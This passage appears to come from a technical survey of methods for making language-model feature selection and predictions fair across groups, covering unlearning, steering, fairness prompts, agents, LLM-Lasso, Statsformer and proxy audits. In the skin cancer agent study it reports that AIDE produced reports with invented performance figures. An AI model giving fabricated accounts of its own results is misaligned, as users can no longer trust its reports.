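| Open-weight model | Also change the model's general associations, still with no way to measure a gap | Also train the language model itself to reduce the measured gap |

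Most of the difficulty comes from the missing data. Equalized odds depends on who applied to a bank and who repaid, and a language model's weights do not contain that information. Jeong and colleagues had the weights of Llama-2, but they could not have determined from them whether the features it selected served women worse than men.

Closed weights matter more when the language model makes the predictions itself, because group DRO and last-layer retraining would then need its gradients or embeddings. Closed weights also matter when an analyst wants to change the model's associations so that it selects better features for every later task.

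### Partial access to closed models

Some providers offer log probabilities as well as text, though Xian and colleagues report that OpenAI limited them for GPT-4o to protect its intellectual property. If log probabilities are unavailable, the analyst can ask the same question several times and count the answers, or ask the model to state a probability. These methods make the output more precise but add no information about the bank's groups.

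Fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's examples, can change the model itself. Liu and colleagues used it to narrow GPT-3.5's gap between men and women, so a closed model can become fairer on a task if the customer has data. But if the service accepts only examples of good answers, the customer can change the mix of examples and not the loss, and so still cannot impose the constraints described above.

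A fixed model version lets an auditor repeat a selection later, but the provider can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the GPT-3 model used in LMPriors. These examples all involve older OpenAI models. Access differs between models and changes over time, so an analyst has to check the provider's current documentation for the exact model in use.

### Retraining and steering open-weight models

With open weights and labelled data, an analyst could train the selector itself to be fair. For example, the reward that Memar and colleagues used to retrain Qwen2.5-7B could also subtract the subgroup performance gap:

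R(S) = performance(S) − 0.01 × |S| / d − μ × gap(S)

where μ sets the importance of the gap. Nobody appears to have tried this. Published work on open-weight models has mostly tried to reduce stereotypes in general.

Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, used questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. They retrained three small models to minimise

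L = −λ₁L_unlearn + λ₂L_learn + λ₃L_gap + λ₄L_norm

The first two terms make the stereotyped answer less likely and the opposite answer more likely. L_gap is the squared difference between the two probabilities, and L_norm keeps the model close to its original behaviour on neutral text. L_gap matters because an earlier unlearning method, which lacked it, reversed the stereotype in two of the models. With that method, Gemma 2's probability for the stereotyped answer fell from 0.807 to 0.000, while a balanced model's would be 0.5.

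The researchers then trained the original and altered models to make predictions from rows of three datasets, written out as text. The table shows the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, and then the equalized-odds gap between men and women in each task.

| Model | Stereotype gap | Employment | Census income | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
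| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

The stereotype gap shrank by 85% to 93%, but the equalized-odds gap shrank by only 4% to 11% on the two larger datasets. On German credit, which has 1,000 records, the equalized-odds gap changed much more, in both directions, and nearly doubled for Llama. Arzaghi and colleagues report that the improvement in equalized odds is statistically significant, but their test is based on how many comparisons improved (eight of nine), not on the size of each change.

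Steering changes a model's internal state while it answers, without changing its weights. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) first trains a simple classifier to recognise the internal states that precede stereotyped answers. It then computes the average difference in internal state across 110 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the answer is biased. When the classifier detects bias in a new case, the method adds that average difference to the model's state to push it towards an unbiased answer.

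One question in the BBQ benchmark asks whether a 58-year-old or a 28-year-old forgot a meeting, when the text does not contain the answer. FairSteer raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on BBQ from 71.0% to 90.2%. Its classifier was also trained on data from BBQ, so results on other benchmarks are a better guide. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 58.0% on UNQOVER, another question set. But on CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than its counterpart, the bias score fell only from 67.8 to 66.8. None of these tests involves choosing features. A stereotyped answer about a forgotten meeting is easy to label, but judging whether a score of 0.7 for postcode is biased requires knowing how well postcode predicts the outcome.

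Xian and colleagues raise the more basic objection that group fairness depends on the data for a particular task, so it is unclear whether removing stereotypes from a model will improve group fairness. Earlier research on the link was mixed, and Arzaghi and colleagues say their experiments do not establish a direct relationship between how much stereotyping falls and how much fairness improves. In the two-feature example, removing stereotypes would not improve fairness, because even a language model without them could have chosen the credit record, which was the more accurate feature overall.

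## Asking the model to be fair in the prompt

A bank that uses a closed language model can ask it in the prompt to be fair. This takes almost no effort and needs no data. It can work for a simple request, such as leaving out a named column, but group fairness is much harder to get by asking.

### What an instruction leaves out

Suppose the bank has a language model decide on loan applicants one at a time, and adds to every prompt: "Approve men and women at the same rate." The decision about person i is

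ŷᵢ = M(prompt(xᵢ, instruction))

but the instruction is about two averages:

average of ŷᵢ over all women = average of ŷᵢ over all men

A single prompt doesn't contain these averages. If the model would approve 40% of men and 30% of women without the instruction to be fair, equalizing the rates would require it to approve one in seven of the women it would have refused. It can't work that out from one application, so the instruction might raise the women's rate by two percentage points or by twenty. Equalized odds is harder to achieve because it also depends on which applicants will repay.

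The fairness methods described earlier compare groups across past cases during training, and many have a numerical setting that trades accuracy against fairness. A prompt has no such setting. "Be fair" and "be as fair as possible" are different requests, but nobody can predict what gap between groups either will produce.

For feature selection the problem is worse, because the prompts contain no applicants at all.

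### Three instructions for one classifier

*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (Atwood, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) tested fairness instructions on PaLM 2 S, a Google model from 2023. The model classified online comments as toxic or not, and the study measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless ones. Without a fairness instruction, this false positive rate was 89% higher for comments about Muslims, and 48% higher for comments about Jews, than for comments about Christians.

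The researchers then added one of three sentences to every prompt: a request to be as fair as possible, a request for fairness towards comments about religion, or a request that named the group, for example Jewish people. According to the paper, false positive rates for both groups were still about 40% higher than for Christians. The prompts either left the disparity high or reduced it but made the classifier worse. The two vaguer requests slightly improved the classifier's performance in some cases.

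For comparison, the researchers trained a small correction on labelled comments and added it to the model's output. The correction reduced the disparity with little loss of performance, and a setting adjusted the trade-off between the two. The experiment covered one model, one dataset and a few handwritten prompts, and the researchers note that larger models might respond better.

### Instructions that a program tests and rewrites

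*Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2025) evaluates language models' predictions of outcomes from rows of four datasets: two on income, one on German credit and one on public health insurance. It measures fairness between men and women by the parity ratio, which is the lower of the two groups' rates of positive predictions divided by the higher. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

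The first attempts used handwritten instructions on the older census income data. One told the model to ignore sex, another to give men and women the positive label equally often, and a third to give it to women slightly more often. These instructions raised the parity ratio in some of the four open-weight models, but none worked consistently across all four.

The researchers then compared four more elaborate methods:

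- **Prompt optimisation.** A language model writes a fairness instruction, receives the resulting parity ratio and each group's rate of positive predictions, and writes a new one. It repeats this 100 times.
- **Soft prompt tuning.** Instead of words, the method adjusts the numbers that represent 50 tokens inside the model, using a loss with a fairness penalty.
- **Choice of examples.** Each prompt includes records of similar people of the same sex as the person in question. The analyst varies the share of positive examples separately for men and women.
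- **Self-revision.** The model makes predictions for 40 people at once, compares the rates for men and women, and changes some predictions if they differ by more than 15 percentage points.

All the methods except soft prompt tuning, which needs access to the model's internals, work by prompting alone. The table shows results for two of the models on the older census data.

| Method | Works with prompts only | Llama 3 8B: parity ratio | Llama 3 8B: accuracy | Mistral 7B: parity ratio | Mistral 7B: accuracy |
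|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | Yes | 0.78 | 77% | 0.36 | 83% |
| Prompt optimisation | Yes | 0.94 | 77% | 0.55 | 81% |
| Choice of examples | Yes | 0.94 | 76% | 0.93 | 80% |
| Soft prompt tuning | No | 0.94 | 73% | 0.90 | 75% |

In tests on larger models, self-revision raised the parity ratio of Claude Sonnet, a closed model, from 0.50 to 0.98 on the same data, while accuracy fell from 79% to 73%. On the health insurance data, the ratio fell from 0.77 to 0.72.

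These results are much better than those of Atwood and colleagues, mainly because the methods use feedback. Prompt optimisation still adds a sentence to the prompt, but a program picks a good one after measuring the effects of many candidates. As Cherepanova and colleagues raised the share of positive examples for women, Llama 3 8B gave more women the positive label, until their rate exceeded the men's. However, this method requires knowing each person's sex and deliberately treats men and women differently, which a bank may not be allowed to do.

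The parity ratio is also an easier target than the false positive rate, because an analyst can compute it without knowing the true outcomes. Improving the parity ratio can make other measures worse. On the newer income data, choosing examples raised Mistral 7B's parity ratio from 0.86 to 0.99, but its equalized-odds ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59. The reported parity ratios are probably somewhat too high, since the researchers used the test set to pick the best prompts.

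### Which examples to include

Other studies have looked for the best examples to put in the prompt. Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on the older census data. With no examples, its accuracy was 68.6% and its parity ratio was 0.41. With examples balanced by sex and income, these rose to 73.1% and 0.65. With only women as examples, half of them with high incomes, the results were slightly higher still, at 73.3% and 0.68.

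The sex stated in the examples itself affected the parity ratio. When the researchers relabelled the women in one set of examples as men and changed nothing else, the ratio fell from 0.71 to 0.59. When they relabelled men as women in another set, it rose from 0.51 to 0.59.

Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025), in *SMITE*, add an explicit trade-off. Their method tries sets of examples on labelled records that resemble the new cases and keeps the set with the lowest

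α × share of wrong predictions + (1 − α) × difference in positive rates

This gives the user a numerical setting, α, for a model they can access only through prompts. But the calculation takes place outside the model and, like conventional fairness methods, needs records with known outcomes.

### Many cases in one prompt

If the difficulty is that a prompt contains only one case, the prompt can include more. *Few-Shot Fairness* (Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called FABLE, which puts twelve people into one prompt with a definition of fairness. Because a model's answer can depend on where a person appears in the list, FABLE shuffles the order five times and takes a majority vote on each person. A revised version of the paper tests Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Mistral Small on census income, COMPAS and law school admissions.

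The researchers count a batch as fair if the groups' rates of positive predictions differ by no more than 20 percentage points. With six people from each group, that allows a difference of at most one person. The next table shows the share of fair batches when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Dataset | No fairness definition | With a group fairness definition |
|---|---|---|
| Census income: sex | 61% | 66% |
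| COMPAS: race | 46% | 56% |
| Law school admission: race | 46% | 54% |

Adding a definition of group fairness to the prompt increased the share of fair batches in all 72 comparisons, some of which included examples. Asking the model to check and revise its answers added about four more points. But even with a definition, many batches failed a fairly loose test.

Accuracy also fell in all 72 comparisons. Without examples, it dropped from 67.8% to about 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The four definitions of group fairness tested did not require this loss. The researchers built every batch so that half of each group had a positive true outcome, so a perfectly accurate model would have satisfied all four.

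Some of the improvement may come from making fewer positive predictions, because a model that makes none gives both groups the same result. Mistral Small had the highest fairness score on the census data, but its F1 score was 0.28, so it probably identified few of the high earners.

The experiment also leaves the main idea partly untested. Both conditions used batches, and the paper reports no comparison with one person per prompt, so it cannot show how much batching helped. The researchers did not measure whether the model followed the particular fairness definition it was given. They scored all four definitions by positive rates, including equalized odds, which the model could not have checked because it did not know the true outcomes.

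The models did much better on individual fairness, which means that a person's result stays the same when only the sensitive attribute changes. Each prompt contained two versions of the same person's record. On the census data, asking for equal treatment raised the share of matching answers from 62% to 99%. This is an easy test because the model can compare the two records directly.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports worse results from a more realistic test, in which five models scored Japanese résumés. All five favoured women, even when the prompt told them to disregard the candidate's name and gender. The researchers conclude that the models inferred gender mainly from the name. An instruction to ignore an attribute may therefore work when a model compares two matching records side by side but fail when a single record contains a strong clue to that attribute.

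### Prompting compared with conventional methods

A better prompt can make a model fairer but still leave it less fair than an ordinary classifier. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* compared eight prompting methods with eight conventional fairness methods on the same data. The prompting methods varied the examples in the prompt but did not add instructions to be fair. They gave GPT-4o mini 16 examples per prompt, while the conventional methods had the full training data. The table averages the results of the eight methods of each kind for four of the six tasks. The gap is the difference between groups' true positive rates, in percentage points.

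| Task | Accuracy: conventional | Accuracy: prompting | Gap: conventional | Gap: prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income: sex | 83.4% | 78.5% | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| COMPAS: sex | 64.4% | 61.4% | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| COMPAS: race | 64.0% | 59.0% | 9.5 | 49.1 |
| Credit card default: sex | 81.0% | 66.9% | 0.7 | 4.6 |

The researchers repeated the two census tasks, on sex and race, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The conventional methods were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. These comparisons used averages over all eight prompting methods, and some individual results were better than the averages. With one of the methods based on Hu, Liu and Du's search for examples, GPT-5 reached 82.7% accuracy with a gap of 7.4 points between men and women, which was narrower than the average gap for the conventional methods. The best conventional method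 did better on both measures, with 84.5% accuracy and a gap of 2.8 points.

This seems to contradict Cherepanova and colleagues, whose prompted models often did better than a conventional classifier with a fairness constraint, but they trained that classifier on only 50 labelled records. A language model's general knowledge is a large advantage with so little data, whereas conventional methods can learn the patterns from tens of thousands of records.

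The mix of people in the test set explains another part of the conflict. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* reports that earlier studies, including that of Hu, Liu and Du, typically used test sets with equal numbers from each group and each outcome. It tested the same prompting methods on 512 balanced cases and on 512 random ones from the census data. The difference in positive rates was on average 138% larger on the random cases.

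Balancing the test set gives both groups the same base rate. In the earlier mortgage example, unequal base rates alone made the bank select older applicants more often. Balancing can therefore shrink the difference in positive rates without any change to the model. FABLE's batches had the same balance, so its scores might also be worse on ordinary applicants.

The gap in true positive rates should not depend on the balance in this way. For sex it hardly changed, from 9.3 points on the balanced cases to 8.9 on the random ones, but for race it rose from 9.0 to 17.2 points. Some of that rise may be noise, because a random sample of 512 people contains few high earners from the smaller racial group.

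### Agents that build the whole model

The instructions so far applied to a language model's own predictions. In the skin cancer study, Richter and colleagues gave instructions to agents that write, run and improve the code for a separate model. They used AIDE on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, and Amazon's MLZero on GPT-4.1. The training set had over 17,000 photographs labelled by skin tone, and the test set had 656 others.

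The researchers wrote four increasingly detailed instructions and ran each agent seven times per instruction. They then read the code to see what the agents had done about skin tone.

| Instruction | AIDE | MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| Classify lesions as malignant or benign | No fairness code; skin tone not used | About half the programs use skin tone as an input |
| Also be fair towards skin tone | No fairness code; skin tone not used | Use skin tone as an input and reweight the diagnoses |
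| Also keep the AUROC gap between light and dark skin minimal | 3 of 7 measure the gap and try to reduce it | Similar to the row above; 2 also report AUROC by group |
| Also consider methods such as reweighting by group | 7 of 7 measure fairness and try to improve it | 2 of 7 reweight by skin tone |

More detailed instructions produced more fairness code, especially from AIDE, but the classifiers did not become fairer. Their predictions for photographs of the darkest skin were often little better than guessing, and giving those photographs more weight in training did not fix this.

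The experts' better results may come partly from their methods. Their fairest pipeline first removed duplicate and noisy photographs, and all their pipelines used both overall AUROC and the gap between skin tones to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to keep. Agents can write such code too, so they may fail because of how they search. They normally keep the program with the best predictive performance, and asking for fairness in the prompt does not necessarily change that.

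Users could not rely on the agents' own reports either. A bug in AIDE stopped many of its programs from running, but AIDE still produced reports with invented performance figures. The researchers fixed the bug before the main experiment.

The study was small, with 28 runs per agent on one task, and results varied widely between runs. It tested models from 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. It is good evidence that fairness code does not guarantee a fair classifier, but weak evidence about what agents can do at the end of 2026.

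### From predictions to features

None of these experiments tests whether a fairness instruction improves a list of features, because most concern predictions about people and the agents worked with photographs. Studies of generated code come closer, because the model decides which attributes a program will use. In those studies, specific instructions worked best, such as Bui and colleagues' list of forbidden attributes. General requests can increase bias. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 343 programming tasks, and step-by-step reasoning and a fairness-minded persona both made bias worse. Bias also remained common when Chen and colleagues tried worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and a group of agents that audited and revised the code.

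An instruction to omit a column suits feature selection well because anyone can check whether the column is on the list. Asking for equal approval or error rates across groups is unsuitable, since the list doesn't determine those rates. FABLE's approach has no direct equivalent here. Putting all the column names in one prompt lets the model compare columns but doesn't tell it how its choices will affect each group.

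Prompt optimisation could be applied to feature selection if the bank has labelled data. As in the version of LLM-Seq suggested earlier, the language model would receive feedback on the worst-served group, but here it would use that feedback to rewrite the instruction. No published study appears to have tried this.

Even a better list of features might not narrow the gap. In the earlier two-feature example, adding the savings-club record helped foreign-born applicants only if the bank also changed how it trained or used the downstream model. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues had a language model predict housing outcomes, adding up to ten more features to the prompt did not reliably make its predictions fairer than using only the most predictive one, and sometimes widened the differences between groups.

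## Enforcing fairness outside the closed model

A bank that cannot change a closed language model still controls its own records, its downstream model and its final decisions. It can treat the language model's answer as one input and use data to enforce fairness afterwards. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* gives a reason to prefer this route, since conventional fairness methods beat prompting in that study. Fine-tuning a language model on the full training set worked much better than prompting, but it was never significantly fairer than the conventional methods, and it predicted significantly better in only 37.5% of comparisons.

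The bank can use its data to override the language model's scores, correct the downstream model's predictions, or test a list of features before using it.

### Scores that data can overrule

With LLM-Score, a feature that misses the cutoff is gone, however useful it is in the bank's own records. A softer approach treats the scores as a prior, meaning a starting belief that data can change. Zhang, Goto and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, did this with the LASSO, and Robert Tibshirani, who proposed the original method, was one of the researchers. The ordinary LASSO penalises the weight on every feature at the same rate. LLM-Lasso penalises a feature less if the language model gave it a high score. One version minimises

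½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − α − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ| / wⱼ^η

Here wⱼ is the language model's score for feature j, λ sets the overall penalty, and η sets how much the scores affect each feature's penalty. When η is 0, the method is the ordinary LASSO. When η is 1, a feature with a score of 5 gets a fifth of the penalty of a feature with a score of 1. The analyst chooses η by cross-validation, so the scores' influence should depend on the data.

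That safeguard can fail. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, simulated datasets with 100 or 250 rows and 1,000 features, only 20 of which mattered, and supplied artificial scores that ranged from random to perfect. Good scores helped a great deal, but with mediocre ones LLM-Lasso's error in estimating the weights was up to 1.64 times that of the ordinary LASSO, because cross-validation still gave the scores weight. In one such setting, LLM-Lasso included 35.6% of the irrelevant features with a score of 5 but none of the relevant features with a score of 1. If a language model gives the savings-club record too low a score because people rarely write about it, LLM-Lasso may leave it out even when the bank's data show that it matters.

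Skinner and colleagues propose a more cautious prior. Before seeing any data, their method gives feature j the following probability of belonging in the model:

θⱼ = s × wⱼ^η / (average of w^η over all features)

where s is the share of features expected to matter. Suppose s is 2%, η is 1 and the average score is 2. A feature with a score of 5 then starts at 5%, and one with a score of 1 starts at 1%. The method learns η from the data and starts with even odds that η is 0, in which case it ignores the scores. With random scores, it did about as well in the simulations as the same method without scores.

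The researchers also tried it on unpublished records of heart surgery patients, with scores from GPT-5.2. The task was to predict a rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney injury, in five groups: patients over 80, female smokers, Black men, people with liver disease and people with weakened immune systems. Each group had 163 to 265 patients and more than 1,000 features. The scores reduced the prediction error of one standard method, spike-and-slab, by 5% on average, ranging from under 1% for liver disease to about 9% for female smokers. However, a second standard method, used without any language model, did better in four groups and practically as well for Black men. Asking GPT-5.2 for the probabilities directly, instead of for scores from 1 to 5, raised the error of spike-and-slab in every group.

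Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, apply the idea to several types of model at once. Their framework, Statsformer, works as follows:

1. A language model scores each feature once.
2. The program trains four types of model, including the LASSO and random forests (collections of decision trees), each with different levels of trust in the scores. One level is always zero.
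3. Each model predicts outcomes for rows that it did not see in training.
4. The program finds the weighted average of the models that best predicts those outcomes.

The researchers proved that the result is no worse than the best such average, apart from a statistical error that shrinks as the number of rows grows. Since some of the models ignore the scores, bad scores should do little harm. When the researchers inverted the scores to favour irrelevant features, Statsformer did about as well as a version with no scores. For four of the eight datasets, the table shows how much Statsformer with genuine scores from OpenAI's o3 improved on the version with no scores. The last column is the reduction in 1 − AUROC, the distance from a perfect ranking.

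| Dataset | Rows | Features | Reduction in error rate | Reduction in 1 − AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 1,000 | 16 | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Lung cancer | 1,017 | 1,000 | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| Leukaemia | 189 | 1,000 | 25.9% | 45.4% |

The scores were most useful where there were many features and few rows. On ordinary bank data they added little.

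All of these methods protect average accuracy, but they can still make predictions worse for some groups. Suppose 80% of applicants were born in the country, and relying on the scores makes predictions one percentage point more accurate for them but three points less accurate for applicants born abroad. Overall accuracy rises by 0.2 points, so relying on the scores would do better in validation. To protect each group, step 4 of Statsformer could choose the weights that minimise the highest loss of any group, as group DRO does in training.

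This would be easy to compute because the models are already trained and only their weights change. No one appears to have tested this suggestion.

A simpler hybrid gives the language model some of the data. In *LLM4FS*, Li and Xiu (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini about 200 rows of data and told them to run standard selection methods on it, such as a random forest. This worked better than choosing features by name on four of the datasets that Jeong and colleagues had used, including German credit and diabetes, but results were unstable with methods other than the random forest. When Li and Xiu ran the code that the models returned, they got the same importance scores. The scores therefore came from the statistical method rather than from associations with the feature names, which removes one source of social bias.

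It does not remove bias in the data, and a group that makes up a tenth of customers would have only about 20 of the 200 rows. Choosing features by data does not ensure fairness either. When Lee and colleagues put a random forest's top feature into their prompts about housing, the largest gap between groups usually grew. Li and Xiu also warn that sending rows to a language model may expose private records.

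### Correcting the predictions

Xian and colleagues leave the closed model as it is and train a small classifier on its answers. Their method is for language models that make the predictions themselves. Suppose a bank asks one whether an applicant will repay, and wants equalized odds between applicants born in the country and abroad. The method has three steps:

1. **Ask about the outcome and the group.** One multiple-choice prompt asks whether the applicant will repay. Two more ask where the applicant was probably born, first on the assumption that they will repay and then on the assumption that they will not.
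2. **Read the probabilities.** The log probabilities of the answer choices give a probability for each combination of outcome and group. If the interface hides them, the bank can estimate them by asking repeatedly.
3. **Calibrate and train.** A logistic regression on labelled records adjusts the probabilities to match what happened to real applicants. A conventional fairness algorithm then trains a classifier on the adjusted numbers.

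With two outcomes and two groups, the classifier has only four inputs. For example, an applicant might have these probabilities:

| | Repays | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Born abroad | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A loan applicant has a 0.75 chance of repaying and a 0.40 chance of having been born abroad. A bank that normally approves only applicants above 0.80 would refuse this person. To bring approval rates between groups closer together, a fair classifier might add a fifth of the second probability to the first. The score is then 0.83, so the bank approves the loan. The method relies on a mathematical result that the best fair classifier needs only these probabilities, provided they are accurate, and can often be a weighted sum like this one.

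The researchers tested GPT-4o and three open-weight models on five datasets. They removed sex and race from the three tables of personal records, so the models had to infer the group from the other columns.

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older census income | Income over $50,000 | Sex | 2,000 |
| Newer census income | Income over $50,000 | Race, five categories | 10,000 |
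| COMPAS | Reoffending | Race, two categories | 2,000 |
| Biographies | Occupation, out of 28 | Sex | 20,000 |
| Online comments | Toxic or not | Religion mentioned | 20,000 |

The method gave good trade-offs between accuracy and fairness on all five, with GPT-4o as well as the open models. The researchers could also train fair classifiers on the open models' embeddings, which aren't available from closed models, but the few probabilities from the prompts worked better. This may be because an embedding from the smallest model has 4,096 numbers, more than the 2,000 training examples for the older census data, so a classifier can easily overfit.

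On the older census data, the elicited probabilities did best with fewer than 1,000 training examples. With more, a fair classifier trained on the original columns overtook them, and with the most data, embeddings did best. The method may also need more labelled data than the training examples alone, because the researchers used another 5,000 labelled records to pick the best trade-offs.

When the researchers left out questions about the group, results got worse in most cases, but not on COMPAS, where the model's answers contained little information about race. A classifier trained to predict race from those answers had an accuracy of about 66%, averaged over the two groups, compared with 50% by chance.

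If the language model only selects features, the bank doesn't need the first two steps, because its own downstream model already gives a probability of repayment for each applicant. The bank can train a second model to estimate the group, or use recorded group membership where the law allows, and apply the same fairness algorithm. This works even if the language model that selected the features is closed.

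Step 1 has no useful equivalent for feature selection, because a prompt about a column can produce a probability that the column is important, but a fairness algorithm needs probabilities about people. Correcting predictions cannot restore information missing from the chosen features. A classifier that adds points for a high chance of having been born abroad uses national origin indirectly, so it may raise the same legal problem as using the group label.

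### Testing the chosen features

An audit of the list can look for features that matter much more for one group than for others. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2024) gives an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which teachers steer bright majority students towards finance and bright minority students towards mathematics. A model that identifies bright students by whether they study finance will find most of them but miss those in the minority.

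For a feature j and a subgroup g, the researchers define the average feature importance disparity as

| average importance of j within g − average importance of j overall |

Standard methods such as SHAP, which divides a model's prediction into contributions from each feature, can measure a feature's importance for each person. Comparing importance across a few groups is easy, but the number of combinations, such as older unmarried women, grows exponentially with the number of sensitive attributes. One algorithm searches for the subgroup with the largest disparity without checking every combination. In about half of its tests on four datasets, it found a subgroup with a larger disparity than any group defined by a single attribute.

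On COMPAS, the algorithm found that the number of prior offences mattered much more for a subgroup of about 9% of defendants, mostly Native American and African American men. The model's accuracy was about one percentage point lower for them, and its false positive rate about one point higher. Training a separate model for the subgroup raised accuracy by 7% and cut the false positive rate by 7.5%. Dropping the number of prior offences as a feature narrowed the disparities moderately but made predictions noticeably worse.

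A large disparity is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove unfairness. Some of the subgroups the algorithm found had better results than average on some measures. Even when a model does perform worse for a subgroup, the cause may be how the feature was recorded. For example, Chang and colleagues suggest that police may treat the men in the COMPAS subgroup differently, which would distort the men's records of prior offences.

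To use this on a language model's list, the bank should compute importance in a model trained on all its columns, because a column left out of the model has no importance to measure. That model should also include the group label. In the earlier two-feature example, the most accurate model without the label always follows the credit record, so the savings club has no importance for anyone and the audit finds no disparity. With the label, the model uses the savings club for applicants born abroad, and the disparity appears. The bank can leave the label out of the model it finally uses.

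A different audit looks for proxies. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, argues that average measures such as correlation can miss them. A feature may reveal nothing about most people but almost identify a few, and a flexible model can use that. The test therefore looks at each value or range R of a feature and flags the feature if, for any of them,

P(Z = 1 | X in R) ≥ T, with T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

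Here Z = 1 means that a person belongs to the group, and π is the group's share of the population. B is the strength of evidence required, measured as how many times more common the value must be among group members than among everyone else. If B is 19 and 20% of applicants were born abroad, T is 83%, so a postcode where 85% of applicants were born abroad would fail the test. For a group that makes up only 3% of applicants, T falls to 37%, so the test can also catch proxies for small groups.

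On the older census data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. Mutual information, a common average measure, was misleading on country of birth. It ranked "United States" as more informative than "China", "India" or "Vietnam" about whether someone was Asian or Pacific Islander.

Sharma also proposes altering a flagged feature instead of deleting it. A second model uses the other features to compute a correction for each person, then adds it to the flagged feature to make group membership harder to infer from it. In newer census data from California, a low level of education was a proxy for the category "some other race". Deleting education reduced AUROC from 0.896 to 0.887. One corrected version kept about three-quarters of education's contribution, while the group's highest share in any range fell from 29% to 16%. Sharma set B at 3 for this example;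 at 19, education would not have counted as a proxy. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the method.

The test covers one feature at a time, so it misses columns that reveal a group only in combination. It also doesn't account for how useful a feature is, so it could remove one that a group needs. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applicants were born abroad, and 40% of them pay into a savings club, compared with 1% of the other applicants. Then 800 of the 880 club members, or 91%, would have been born abroad, and the savings-club column would fail the test. An auditor measuring feature importance might recommend adding the same column. The bank has to decide whether the column's value to those applicants justifies what it reveals about them.

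### Choosing among several lists

These known methods could be combined into a procedure that works with any closed model, though no published study appears to have tested the full procedure.

1. Divide the labelled records into three parts, for training, choosing and final testing, with every group in each part.
2. Ask the language model for several lists of the same length. Vary the prompt, for example by asking which features matter for people with little credit history. Add lists from the LASSO, from separate selection within each group and from random choice.
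3. Remove lists that contain forbidden columns, and review any proxies.
4. Train the same type of downstream model on each list, once for overall accuracy and once for the worst-served group.
5. Measure each model's performance M within each group on the second part of the data.
6. Keep the list S and training method h with the best result for the worst-served group: max over (S, h) of min over g of M(g, S, h).
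7. Measure the chosen model once on the final part, and report the results for every group.

Step 6 compares the worst group's performance, not the gap between groups, because a model that is equally bad for everyone has no gap. Step 4 includes two kinds of training because a better list may not help without it. In the two-feature example, the results would be:

| List | Trained for | Born in the country | Born abroad | Worst group |
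|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit record | Overall accuracy | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Savings club | Overall accuracy | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Both | Overall accuracy | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Both | Worst-served group | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The procedure would pick the last row, even though applicants born in the country lose 15 points. The bank may therefore want to set a minimum overall accuracy before it starts.

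In this procedure the language model only proposes lists, so its biases matter less. A biased list is chosen only if it works better for the worst-off group than every other candidate. But the procedure cannot find a useful column that all the candidates leave out, which is why step 2 includes lists from other selectors. Comparing the language model's lists with those from random choice and the LASSO also shows whether the model contributes anything.

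### Agents that run the fairness tools

An agent, like those in the skin cancer study, can also run conventional fairness tools on the data itself. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FairAgent*, built such a system as a web application. The user uploads a dataset, and the system:

1. summarises the columns, missing values and correlations;
2. suggests the outcome to predict and the sensitive attributes to protect;
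3. prepares the data and trains ordinary models as a baseline;
4. trains a model with a standard fairness method and adjusts its settings until the gap is close to a limit set by the user.

The user can override the suggested attributes, fairness measure and method. The researchers tested the system on census income and law school data with five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. They limited the gap in either statistical parity or equalized odds to 0.05, with a tolerance of 0.01. All 40 reported gaps were between 0.04 and 0.06.

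The choice of language model usually made little difference. With one of the two fairness methods, accuracy on the census data under statistical parity was between 84.2% and 84.4% with all five models. This suggests that accuracy depended mainly on the conventional fairness algorithm. The other method clearly failed once, reaching only 72.5% on the law school data with Gemini 2.0, compared with about 90% with the other models. Dai and colleagues do not describe how they separated the data used to adjust the settings from the data used to measure the gap, so the gaps might be larger for new people.

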